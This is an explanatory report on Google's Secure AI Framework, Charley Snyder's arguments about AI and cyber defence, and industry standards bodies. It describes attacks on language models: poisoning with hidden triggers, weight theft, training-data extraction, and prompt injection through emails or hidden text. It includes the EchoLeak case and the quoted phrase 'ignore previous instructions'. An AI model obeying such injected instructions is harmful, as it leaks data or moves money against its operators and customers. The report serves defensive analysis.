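# Charley Snyder and Google's case for industry AI security standards

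## Who is Charley Snyder, and what is Google's Secure AI Framework?

Charley Snyder is Google's head of security policy. The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is voluntary guidance that Google published on 8 June 2023 to help organisations that build or use artificial intelligence protect it from attack. Snyder has publicly presented SAIF as a way for companies to agree on how to secure AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reports that two other Google security executives, Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, signed the launch announcement. Snyder's name is not on it.

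Snyder's job is to apply Google's expertise and technology to public policy problems of online safety and security, according to InfoconDB's *Charley Snyder*, an undated profile that gives his title in the present tense. He already held that title in February 2024, when he and Venables wrote about AI and cyber defence (Venables and Snyder (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). Before joining Google, he led vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing security flaws, at a large financial institution, unnamed in the profile. Before that, he worked for the US government, including in several roles at the Department of Defense. There he helped create and run Hack the Pentagon, the first US government bug bounty, a scheme that pays outside hackers for reporting flaws. It opened in April 2016 and turned up 138 valid flaws for $150,000, while a comparable audit by an outside firm would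 have cost an estimated $1 million or more, according to USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. In an oral history by Fisher (2021), in *Drive It Like You Stole It*, Alex Romero, who ran security for the systems under test, gave Snyder and his colleague Lisa Wiswell much of the credit for getting the scheme through the bureaucracy.

Google's *Why SAIF?* describes SAIF as a public version of the framework the company uses internally. Much of it applies ordinary security practices to AI systems, though how far those practices carry over depends on the attack. Venables told reporters at the launch that mature organisations already followed many of them elsewhere in their business, and that "you've got to have the basics right" (Axios, *Google lays out its vision for securing AI*). The stated aim was for AI models to be secure by default, meaning that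 they reach users with the safe settings already on.

### The four attacks

In the launch post, Google named four risks specific to AI: theft of the model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection, and extraction of confidential information from the training data.

AI models can be stolen because a trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The file's size is little obstacle to someone who has broken into a cloud account, according to Google's *Risks*, a catalogue on the SAIF website. Google's example is Meta's Llama model, which leaked online, bypassing Meta's licence review. The catalogue has a separate entry for imitation, in which someone sends a model thousands of questions and trains a copy on the answers.

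Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers train large models on text collected from the web, so an attacker can plant material on a public site before they collect it. An insider can also alter stored data. Some poisoned models work normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, which makes the tampering hard to catch in routine testing. Google cites researchers who showed they could pollute popular data sources at minimal cost.

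In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the training process. A user can type the instructions directly, or an attacker can leave them in an email, document or web page that the model will later process. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection, and it matters most for systems that handle messages from strangers.

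Extraction works because models tend to memorise fragments of their training data. Someone who asks the right questions may get names, addresses or other private details. According to a study Google cites, filters that look for word-for-word repetition may not be enough to stop this. Google's current entry is broader than the 2023 wording and also covers leaks of users' conversations and of confidential text in the prompt.

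The catalogue has since grown to 15 risks. Google assigns responsibility for each one to the "model creator", who trains the model, the "model consumer", who builds a product on it, or both. For example, only creators can mitigate data poisoning, but both are responsible for mitigating prompt injection.

### The six elements, applied to a refund assistant

Suppose a retailer uses a language model for customer service. The model reads incoming emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The retailer rents it from an AI company and has tuned it on old support tickets. The tasks this hypothetical retailer faces come from the launch post and from Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a short implementation guide. The guide starts with defining what the AI is for, assembling a team that includes legal, privacy and business staff as well as engineers, and teaching everyone the basics. The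 framework's six elements follow, though Google does not intend them to be done in order.

The first element is to expand existing security foundations to AI. An organisation checks which of its existing controls for data, applications and infrastructure cover the new system, and fills the gaps. It also keeps track of code, training data and outside components. For the retailer, this is mostly familiar work. It gives the assistant its own account, with access only to order records. It keeps the old support tickets in controlled storage and records where each came from, which helps against poisoning. This element also covers Google's launch advice on prompt injection, which is to clean and limit inputs, much as programmers do to guard against attacks on databases.

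Detection and response come second. Google asks organisations to monitor the inputs and outputs of their AI systems, study likely threats, and extend their incident plans to cover problems such as privacy violations by a model. The retailer would store each email with the assistant's reply and any refund it triggered. A sudden rise in refunds, or several payments to one account, would raise an alert, and someone on duty would have the authority to switch off the refund function.

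The third element is automated defence, because Google expects attackers to use AI to work at greater scale. A second model could screen the retailer's mail and hold suspicious refund requests. In its guide, Google advises keeping people in charge of important decisions because AI systems make mistakes. Human oversight is also needed here because the screening model processes the same hostile email as the assistant, so hidden instructions can subvert it as well.

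Under the fourth, an organisation makes its controls consistent across platforms. If the retailer also runs a chat assistant that caps refunds at $50, but its email assistant has no cap, a fraudster will use the email assistant. Google recommends applying the same protections wherever AI is in use, reviewing that use periodically, and avoiding overlapping security frameworks.

The fifth element addresses the need to adapt controls as attacks change. Google recommends regular red teaming, in which friendly hackers attack the organisation's own systems, and feeding their findings back into defences and training data. The retailer's red team might send emails with instructions in white text on a white background or inside an attached image. It would then test the next version of the assistant against each trick that worked.

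Google's last element is to put AI risks in the context of the business. The organisation lists its models, assesses the risk of each use from end to end, agrees with suppliers who is responsible for what, and decides how much risk it will accept. A badly worded reply loses the retailer some goodwill, a fraudulent refund loses it money, and a reply that contains another customer's address is a privacy breach. A sensible retailer would do much of this work before the other five elements, since it determines how strict they need to be.

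The 2023 launch post gave no specific advice on limiting what a model may do with the tools it can reach, such as issuing a refund. Google has since published such advice. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, set out three principles for AI agents, which are systems that act as well as write: agents need well-defined human controllers, their powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe what they do. That October, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced an expanded SAIF 2.0 with the same principles.

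The refund assistant's human controller has to be a member of the retailer's staff, because the customer using it would approve their own refund. Díaz and colleagues want explicit human confirmation before significant financial transactions. Google's *Focus on Agents* sets a broader requirement that the user approve any action that changes user data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. But here the user is the customer, so the approval must come from staff instead. If staff must approve every refund, the retailer loses much of the labour saving it hoped for.

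### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

To support its advice on cleaning inputs, Google wrote in the launch post that "injection techniques like SQL injection have existed for some time" and that organisations could adapt the mitigations. It repeated the comparison in a one-page summary of the framework. The comparison is the most specific technical claim in the original six elements, but it is only partly right.

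SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written web application pastes a visitor's input directly into its queries. For example, a shop might look up orders with `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '...'`, putting whatever the visitor typed between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders.

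Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the email address and supplies the address separately. The database has already fixed the command's structure, so it treats the placeholder's contents only as a value to look up. The visitor's stray quotation mark becomes part of an email address that matches no order.

A language model has no such placeholder. The retailer's instructions and the customer's email reach it as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the model predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can put markers around the email, train the model to give priority to the retailer's instructions, or scan for suspicious wording. These measures make attacks harder, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that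 they do not create the separation that a database enforces. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, he calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous" because it can lead experienced web developers to expect a complete fix, which he thinks may never exist.

In 2023, Google claimed only that adapted mitigations could "help better defend" against such attacks, which is true. But the mitigation it chose to adapt, cleaning inputs, was never the strongest defence against SQL injection. It is weaker still for a language model, because an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. The defence that does solve SQL injection has no equivalent inside the model.

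Díaz and colleagues at Google acknowledged in May 2025 that current language models "do not provide rigorous separation" between instructions and untrusted input. Google's guidance on agents nonetheless tells developers to separate the two unambiguously, often with special control tokens. Developers can separate them in the layout of a prompt, but they cannot be sure the model will treat them differently. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limitation in its own browser agent in December 2025, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The limitation remained in August 2026, according to *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the research blog of the software company Red Hat.

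David C instead proposes assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting the damage with ordinary software outside the model. He borrows a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, it should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger who emails the retailer can ask for a refund but cannot issue one, so the assistant should only be able to ask for one while reading that email. Conventional code then checks that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and that the money goes back to the original card. Staff review large refunds. A hidden instruction can still produce an undeserved refund, but only for someone who bought something, and retailers already know how to handle that kind of fraud.

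Díaz and colleagues warn that fixed rules lack the context a versatile agent needs and can make it less useful. For instance, a customer whose card has expired would have to wait for a person. David C goes further, saying that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

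### Guidance without a pass mark

SAIF is a voluntary framework, not a law or a certification. In the launch post, Google called it a "conceptual framework" and described a different document, ISO/IEC 42001, as the industry's first AI certification standard. The SAIF website offers a risk self-assessment, which an organisation fills in and then discusses with its own technical teams. Google says only that using SAIF could "potentially" help an organisation meet standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

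SAIF's six elements also set no pass-or-fail thresholds, such as how quickly a company must detect an attack, what share of injection attempts its defences must stop, or how large a refund can be before a person must review it. A retailer that approves every refund by hand and one that approves none by hand could both say they follow SAIF. Some of that looseness is reasonable in a framework meant for both hospitals and marketing departments. But two members of Google's security staff, Curry and Chuvakin (2025), write in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* that customers asked for more detailed guidance on putting SAIF into practice. In response, they announced a technical paper that explains how to apply the controls on Google's own cloud platform.

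## What has Snyder argued, and does the argument hold up?

In the Venables and Snyder newsletter of 28 February 2024, Snyder argued that AI can strengthen the world's cyber defences, provided that companies and governments build it on sound foundations now. Venables wrote only a short introduction. Earlier that month, Google had launched an AI Cyber Defense Initiative at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of world leaders.

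Snyder mentions SAIF in one sentence, alongside President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as an example of how industry and government were already dealing with AI's risks. He calls SAIF "a vehicle to collaborate on best practices for securing AI systems" but does not explain why companies should lead that work or how they would settle disagreements. His main complaint is that policy debate had dwelt on risk. He writes that most of his own conversations about AI over the previous year had been about its dangers, and that focusing only on avoiding them would forfeit the benefits.

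Snyder gives three reasons why AI may help defenders more than attackers. First, AI models can learn from all the threat reports and telemetry (records of computer activity) that security teams have spent a decade sharing, which is often more than the teams could use. Second, AI tools could steer programmers towards code that is secure by design, and check mathematically that a system has the properties its designers intended. Third, generative AI can take over tedious work and accept instructions in plain language, which would help organisations with no security staff. Snyder calls the data advantage "fragile" and expects the balance between attackers and defenders to keep shifting.

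His recommendations match the three words in the title of *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), the white paper that Google released in Munich. Developers should secure AI from the ground up and limit defensive systems that act on their own. Governments should empower defenders by avoiding rules that restrict them but not attackers. Researchers should advance the science of defence, because published work tends to focus on demonstrating attacks.

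### How much of the case is Snyder's own?

Snyder's known public record at Google consists of two signed posts, one press interview and one conference panel, though there may be more. Only the February 2024 article mentions SAIF.

The other post, Snyder's *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers* (2023), is about software flaws and does not mention AI, but it contains an early form of his later argument. Snyder writes that "the real story" is the risk that remains after a fix exists, although zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, get the headlines. Device makers are slow to pass patches on, and users are slow to install them. More than a third of the exploited zero-days from 2022 that Google analysed were variants of flaws that vendors had patched incompletely.

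That post also announced the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies on vulnerability law. Snyder joined its advisory committee, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. In SC Media's *Industry launches hacking policy council, legal defense fund to support security research*, he describes the founding members as "a coalition of the willing", chosen with "no real criteria" beyond their investment in the subject. This is the closest he has come on record to saying how an industry group should form. *The Hackers, The Lawyers, And The Defense Fund*, from the hacker conference DEF CON, lists him among the speakers on the panel there about legal defence for hackers.

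Other executives have usually spoken for Google on AI security. Royal Hansen presented SAIF to Congress in December 2025, and has described it as a framework "designed to ensure that AI models are secure by design" (Hansen, 2025). The defender-advantage argument is also a company position. In Nikkei Asia's *Google’s Approach to Security in the Age of AI*, Google's Huntley gives three similar reasons: data, help for weaker organisations, and automation. The white paper has no named authors, and its sentence on SAIF is almost identical to Snyder's. His article is best read as a short, signed version of Google's case, which the white paper explains in more detail.

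### Do attackers need to attack the model?

Snyder makes his most testable claim under his first recommendation. He writes that attackers take the path of least resistance, and "we believe this will seldom require attacks on the model itself". He wants policymakers to give more attention to "mundane" weaknesses in hardware, operating systems and the interfaces between programs. Google's white paper lists matching precautions: hardened infrastructure for training, checks on software suppliers, and protection of the developer's offices against insiders and hijacked accounts.

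Thefts from Google's own customers in 2026 fit this description. Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, was billed $10,138 in about half an hour after attackers used his leaked API key, a password that lets one program call another. Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, woke to charges of about A$17,000, although he thought he had capped his spending at $250. According to *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), Google's systems had automatically moved both customers to billing tiers with spending limits as high as $100,000. The attackers did not need to trick a model. Google refunded both customers but said it had no plans to change the automatic upgrades, which seems inconsistent with its advice to ship products with the safe settings on.

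Research on model theft also partly supports Snyder. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups, only one of which is specific to AI. The others include stolen credentials, bribed or coerced staff, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. A company that followed Snyder's advice on ordinary security would therefore block many of these methods.

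But in all those cases the thief wants the model itself. "Attacks on the model" can mean attacks that exploit some peculiarity of machine learning or attacks that target the model, and Snyder's claim is much stronger on the first meaning. Policymakers who worry about weights mostly mean the second. A single theft does lasting damage, so the frequency of thefts is a poor guide to how much protection the weights need. Nevo and colleagues concluded that keeping the weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

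The white paper has a similar problem. Much of Google's hope for defenders depends on their having better models than attackers, but Google concedes that attackers "can subvert or steal models". If defenders' advantage depends on their models, those models become among the most valuable targets for theft.

Prompt injection is a harder problem for the claim because it does exploit a peculiarity of the model. In February 2024 most language models only produced text, and an attacker who fooled one gained little. An attacker can gain more by fooling an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can act on them. For the retailer's refund assistant, the path of least resistance is an email, which is free to send and requires no stolen password. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One email with hidden instructions could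 make the assistant leak company data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no attack on a customer came to light.

Attackers also copy models by querying them, which requires no break-in. This technique, called distillation, is behind the imitation risk in Google's catalogue. *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, a policy page where Google still makes its 2024 case, links to a February 2026 threat report whose title lists "distillation" first.

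Snyder's premise that attackers take the path of least resistance has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Stolen keys and unpatched servers are still easy ways in. But in products that let a model act on untrusted text, the model is now often the easiest way in, so it is too strong to say that attackers "seldom" go through it.

### Has AI favoured defenders?

Google starts from the defender's dilemma, in which an attacker needs to succeed only once but a defender must succeed every time. Snyder says only that a few factors favour defenders and that policy must keep it that way. In the white paper, Google goes further and predicts that AI tools for finding flaws "will benefit defenders more than attackers", and that attackers will gain much less than ordinary organisations that acquire a capable AI security expert.

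Google supports this with results from its own products. Its Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs found by one type of automated test, leading to hundreds of patches. A small text-processing model raised Gmail's spam detection by 38% over the baseline and cut false alarms by more than 19%. Incident responders saved 51% of their time when they used generative AI to write up their analysis. These are useful gains, but Google measured them against its own earlier tools and methods. They don't show whether defenders are ahead of attackers, who may have sped up more.

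In 2024, Phil Venables gave Cybersecurity Dive a reason to expect defenders to have a lasting advantage. A defender can tune a model on the organisation's own systems and data, he said, whereas an attacker "has to be generic across everything". An attacker who already held all that data would have won anyway. The argument is good for the first break-in but weaker afterwards, because an intruder with one employee's account can start learning about the network from inside, long before reaching everything of value.

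Google also argues that defenders have more to gain from AI because every malicious actor already has some skill, while many small organisations have none. But every malicious actor has some skill only because the definition leaves out people who would attack if they knew how. AI can turn some of those people into attackers, just as it can turn an accounting firm with no security staff into a passable defender.

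Opinion outside Google was less optimistic in 2024. Chris Betz, Venables's counterpart at Amazon's cloud business, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say whether generative AI would help attackers or defenders more. Kelly Shortridge, an engineer at the cloud company Fastly, had called the technology "a solution in search of a problem", especially in security. She thought defenders could already improve their position with modern software engineering. Snyder had made a similar point in 2023.

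The figures since then have mostly worsened for defenders. Google's 2026 paper *Securing the Future* puts the time to exploitation at 1.3 years in 2020 and 1.6 days in 2026, a fall of nearly 300-fold. The term usually means the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. The figure covers only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit, and the fall alone does not show how much of it AI caused. Even so, a company that takes two weeks to test a patch is now often too late, though it had ample time in 2020.

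Defenders are trying to move faster. Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-days, gives software makers a set period to fix a flaw before publishing it. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this period will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (Shepherd, 2026) describes the aim as combating an "AI vulnerability avalanche". The deadline applies only to the maker's fix, which customers still have to install.

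Installing patches was already the weak point before generative AI became common. In an unsigned paper that accompanied Snyder's 2023 post, Google wrote that known but unpatched flaws endanger ordinary users far more than zero-days do. It added that critics often scold organisations for slow patching and overlook how hard patching can be. A model that finds flaws and writes fixes helps with the stages before installation. If a fix then goes uninstalled for weeks, it may also help attackers, who can study it to learn what it repairs. Google's long-term answer is software that tests and installs its own repairs, but the company admitted in *Secure, Empower, Advance* that complete self-healing networks "are not a reality".

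In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is some of the best evidence for Snyder's emphasis on mundane weaknesses, and also evidence that AI has not yet given defenders the advantage, because so many organisations still lack basic protections.

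Venables said the prediction could be judged by whether security teams got more done, watched more of their systems with the same staff, and dealt with known threats faster. Fewer attacks and incidents would then almost certainly follow. He gave it three to five years from early 2024, so it is not due until 2027 at the earliest. Google's figures on staff time suggest that security teams are getting more done, at least inside Google, but attacks have not fallen.

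AI may still favour defenders in the long run. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a developer who removes them before release leaves attackers with fewer to find. AI could also help rewrite old software in languages that prevent whole classes of error. But these benefits go first to new products and well-run companies. Hospitals and water utilities keep old equipment for decades, and attackers can use better tools against it today. The evidence of 2026 is consistent with Snyder's cautious claim that AI could favour defenders under the right policies, but Google's flat prediction that it will do so has little support so far.

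### Where the advice suits Google

Several of the recommendations would help Google sell or build its products. The clearest case is cloud computing, which Google sells. Snyder writes that organisations using cloud services "will particularly benefit" from AI in security, and that similar gains on an organisation's own computers are "very unlikely", because the data available in the cloud makes training easier.

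That reason applies to training a model, which few organisations need to do. A hospital can run a model that somebody else has trained. Google's own example, the Gmail spam model, has only 230,000 parameters, compared with tens of billions in many language models. Google also gave away Magika, a tool that identifies file types to help detect malware, so that others could build it into their own systems. A better argument in the white paper is that a cloud provider's specialists install patches that a small customer might neglect. That argument is not specific to AI. It is strongest for organisations without security staff, and it does not show that a bank with a good security team should move to the cloud.

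Google also described its own spending as part of the initiative. Snyder lists a commitment to invest "billions of dollars" in secure infrastructure for Europe. Google's launch post, *How AI can strengthen digital security*, puts the sum at over $5 billion in data centres from 2019 to the end of 2024, and most of that period had passed by the launch. The research grants came to $2 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Warns Unfair AI Rules Could Empower Hackers, Harming Defense*.

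Snyder argues that a ban on training AI with public material would constrain only companies that obey the law. Such a ban would hurt Google's whole AI business, of which security is a small part. Few attackers train large models themselves, so they would gain little directly from ignoring the ban. But they could gain from models trained in countries without one, which is the stronger form of Snyder's argument. An exemption for security work might address this, though it would be hard to draft because, according to Google, the most effective models start from large public datasets before developers adapt them with private data.

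The white paper also opposes letting users opt out of AI security functions. The argument is sound for spam filters and automatic updates, because one compromised account can endanger everyone else on the network. Google extends it to systems that score whether a transaction looks fraudulent, a kind of product it sells to banks. If a bank freezes a customer's account by mistake, the customer needs a person to review the decision, but Google does not discuss appeals in that passage. A right to appeal would leave the protection in place for everyone else.

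Google wants regulators to promote AI security tools for power grids, hospitals and government networks, and to remove bottlenecks in the rules for buying them. These organisations are frequent targets, and a slow purchase can leave them exposed. But Google warns in the same paper that security tools need sensitive access and are "an inviting target in their own right", which is a reason to vet them carefully before they go into a power station. A faster process could still be thorough, but Google does not say which checks it would drop.

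Google asks governments to write secure AI principles into procurement guidelines and critical infrastructure regulations, and presents SAIF as the way to develop the practices behind those principles. Suppliers to government would then have to follow practices that began as voluntary advice, and companies that already used them internally would have a head start. In the white paper's roadmap, Google also calls on policymakers to "require use of existing, multi-stakeholder standards", but in February 2024 SAIF was still one company's framework.

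## How did Google's framework become part of shared standards?

When Google launched SAIF, it cited SLSA and BeyondCorp, two of its earlier security projects that other organisations had adopted, and wrote that a framework needs the support of a community to succeed in the long term. In July 2024 Google and 13 other organisations launched such a community, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and in 2025 Google gave it part of SAIF. Any effect of SAIF on NIST's published guidance is much harder to find.

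### SLSA and BeyondCorp

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) guards against tampering with a program before it reaches the customer. The system that builds the program produces a record, called provenance, of the source code it used and the steps it took. Customers can check that the record is genuine and matches the program they received. SLSA's levels grade how far customers can trust the record. At level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service has to sign it, and at level 3 that service must also prevent its users from forging it.

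Google had run a similar check on its own production software for years before publishing SLSA in 2021. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now maintains the specification, which several companies write together.

BeyondCorp is Google's way of controlling access to its internal systems. Google developed it after Chinese attacks on the company more than 15 years ago, according to *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025). Many companies at the time trusted any device inside the office network, so an intruder who got in could move around freely. Google began checking every request, wherever the user was, against the user's identity, the health of the device and the context. It published papers on the design from 2014. NIST issued its own guide to this approach, known as zero trust, in 2020. In 2022, the White House gave federal agencies until September 2024 to meet a set of zero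 trust goals.

Google gave itself too much credit when it wrote in the launch post that BeyondCorp "led to the zero trust principles which are industry standard today". The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, was already arguing against reliance on the network perimeter in the mid-2000s, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the term "zero trust" in 2010. Google's contribution was to show that a very large company could work this way.

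SAIF has followed SLSA's route through an industry group, but it lacks the levels that made SLSA easy to share. Nobody can check whether a company follows SAIF's six elements the way a customer can check whether a piece of software meets SLSA level 2.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

Google announced CoSAI on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a US conference. The other founding members were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. Google had spent the previous year bringing them together, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024). So that work was under way in February 2024, when Snyder called SAIF a vehicle for collaboration.

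Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security engineering, told the audience in Aspen that "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation". Many of the members had already written AI security standards or were working on them, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards*. This is a good reason to form a group, since a supplier with five large customers would rather not meet five different sets of requirements, but it also means that members have their own standards to defend. Axios described the group's promise as every company following the same rigorous standards, but Adkins and Venables announced no commitment by members to follow what CoSAI publishes.

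CoSAI belongs to OASIS Open, a consortium that hosts standards and open-source projects. A governing board oversees CoSAI, and a steering committee directs its technical work. Sponsors pay for the project, while technical contributors can take part for free. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the committee. But CoSAI's *Leadership Team* lists Amanda Walker, who leads Google's research on privacy, safety and security, in Google's seat, so one page may be out of date. Neither page lists Snyder. Companies hold most of the board's seats, several universities hold others, and no government agency has one.

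The coalition began with three workstreams:

- **Software supply chains.** Members extend SLSA and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to AI models, so that a buyer can find out where a model came from.
- **Preparing defenders.** They are writing a framework to help security teams decide what to spend money on as attackers' AI improves.
- **Governance.** They are drawing up a list of risks and controls, a checklist, and a scorecard with which companies can assess their own products.

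CoSAI later added a fourth workstream, on secure design for AI agents. By early 2026 the coalition had published principles for agents, frameworks for signing models and for responding to incidents, and a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. It had more than 45 partner organisations in 2026.

The model-signing work builds on SLSA. A developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a finished model so that anyone who downloads it can detect later changes. The retailer with the refund assistant could use the signature to check whether someone had altered the model on its way from the supplier. This check would not detect poisoned training data, because the supplier would have unknowingly signed a poisoned model.

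The scorecard could matter more because SAIF has no pass mark, and the scorecard would be the closest thing to one. According to CoSAI's GitHub page, contributors are still working on it.

### What Google donated

In *A summer of security* (July 2025), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, promised to donate SAIF data to CoSAI. OASIS Open, the coalition's parent body, announced the donation on 16 September in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The release quotes Adkins on "contributing this framework", but it describes a donation of data from SAIF, including a catalogue of risks now called the CoSAI Risk Map. Google kept SAIF itself and announced SAIF 2.0 under its own name a month later. Google and CoSAI now each maintain a map of AI risks, and the two could diverge.

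The Risk Map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Within these areas, it links components to their risks, the controls that reduce each risk, and the party who should act. CoSAI publishes the map as machine-readable files, so a company can load it into its own tools.

Model theft, which Google calls model exfiltration, is an example of how the entries in the original *SAIF Risk Map* connect. Google links the risk to two components, the storage that holds the model and the servers that run it. Poor security in either one introduces the risk, and attacks on those weaknesses expose it. Google lists three controls: an inventory of models and data, limits on who can reach them, and development tools that are secure by default. It makes model creators responsible for the secure tools, and makes model consumers responsible only "if storing models".

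The retailer rents its model, so the weights stay with the AI company, which has to protect them. If the retailer instead downloads a free model to save money, tunes it on old support tickets and runs it on its own servers, it has to protect the tuned weights itself. The original weights are public and not worth stealing, but the tuned weights may have memorised customers' names and addresses. A manager who had never thought of a customer service tool as something to steal could learn this from the map in a few minutes.

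The map does not specify how strong a control must be, so each company sets its own thresholds. A company has access control whether ten engineers share one password or two people must approve every copy of the weights. According to CoSAI's summary of his method, Santos advises companies to start by working out which role they play and finish by building the controls into their software development.

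CoSAI now describes the map as the common language for all four of its workstreams. This is the strongest evidence that part of SAIF is now used beyond Google. It shows that an industry group has adopted Google's vocabulary, but not how many companies have changed their practices.

### Rules for agents

CoSAI's principles for AI agents are close to the three that Google published in 2025, which say that people should govern agents, agents should have limited powers, and outsiders should be able to verify what agents do. CoSAI may have taken these ideas from Google, since Google's paper came first and Google helps run the coalition. But at least the second principle is much older. Security engineers have taught for half a century that a program should have only the access its task requires.

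Agents need common rules more than most AI systems do, because they deal with other companies' software. Suppose the retailer's assistant asks a courier's agent about a lost parcel. The retailer's staff control only their own assistant, so someone must decide who is responsible for a mistake the two agents make together. The courier's agent must not be able to issue refunds just because the assistant trusts its replies. If a thief exploits the exchange, investigators will need records from both companies that they can match up. Neither company can arrange this alone. CoSAI's guide to the Model Context Protocol covers part of the problem, the connection between a model and outside tools.

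### Has SAIF changed anything at NIST?

In 2023 Google promised to keep helping with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It also said it would take part in updates to two older security standards, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001. It described them as "consistent with SAIF elements" but did not promise to get SAIF into any of them.

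SAIF probably had little influence on the AI documents, given their dates. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, more than four months before SAIF came out. ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023, but it had been in drafting for years. Google's staff may well have contributed to both, but that would show the company's influence rather than SAIF's.

Google presented SAIF's six elements at a NIST webinar on 17 January 2024, in slides titled "Secure AI Development @ Google" (Google (2024)). Later that year NIST published its own secure development practices for generative AI. If SAIF influenced NIST's work, the influence is likely to appear in those practices, but the webinar shows only that NIST's staff heard about the framework. Google says on its safety website that its work with bodies such as NIST "contributes to evolving regulatory frameworks", but it does not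 name a text that changed as a result.

A better test is the Cyber AI Profile, NIST's guide to applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists 52 references, and neither SAIF nor CoSAI is among them. Google is cited twice, for a report on attackers' use of AI and for the July 2025 post in which Walker promised the donation. Most of that post is about Google's AI tools for finding software flaws and investigating attacks.

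NIST does cite industry frameworks. Megas and colleagues cite guidance from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, from OWASP, a community of software security specialists, and from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They also cite the AI security framework of one company, Databricks, which sells data and AI software. The draft lists Databricks' controls by number beside particular goals, such as checking that backups are intact before using them. The numbering may have helped Databricks, because an official who needs a reference for one narrow goal can cite "DASF 31", whereas an instruction to "expand strong security foundations" would apply to almost any goal without explaining it.

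Similar wording would not prove influence either. *SAIF in the real world*, by Chuvakin and Stone of Google's cloud business, divides AI security into protecting AI, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use it. NIST's draft has the same three parts, but most people dividing up the subject would probably choose them. Chuvakin and Stone call SAIF an "umbrella framework" whose elements map onto other guidance, including guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Because SAIF is so broad, it is easy to use alongside a NIST document, but its influence on one is hard to detect.

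SAIF or CoSAI could still appear in the final text. NIST asked the public which other frameworks it should cite, and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three more working sessions in April and May, and had planned to release the next draft during 2026. In November, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not limit the subject to superhuman systems.

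NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. It has proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST published an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026 and gave the project its present name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October. For the developers' overlay, NIST (2025) proposed drawing on its own secure development practices and its draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. Any influence SAIF had on this overlay would be indirect, through the practices that followed the 2024 webinar.

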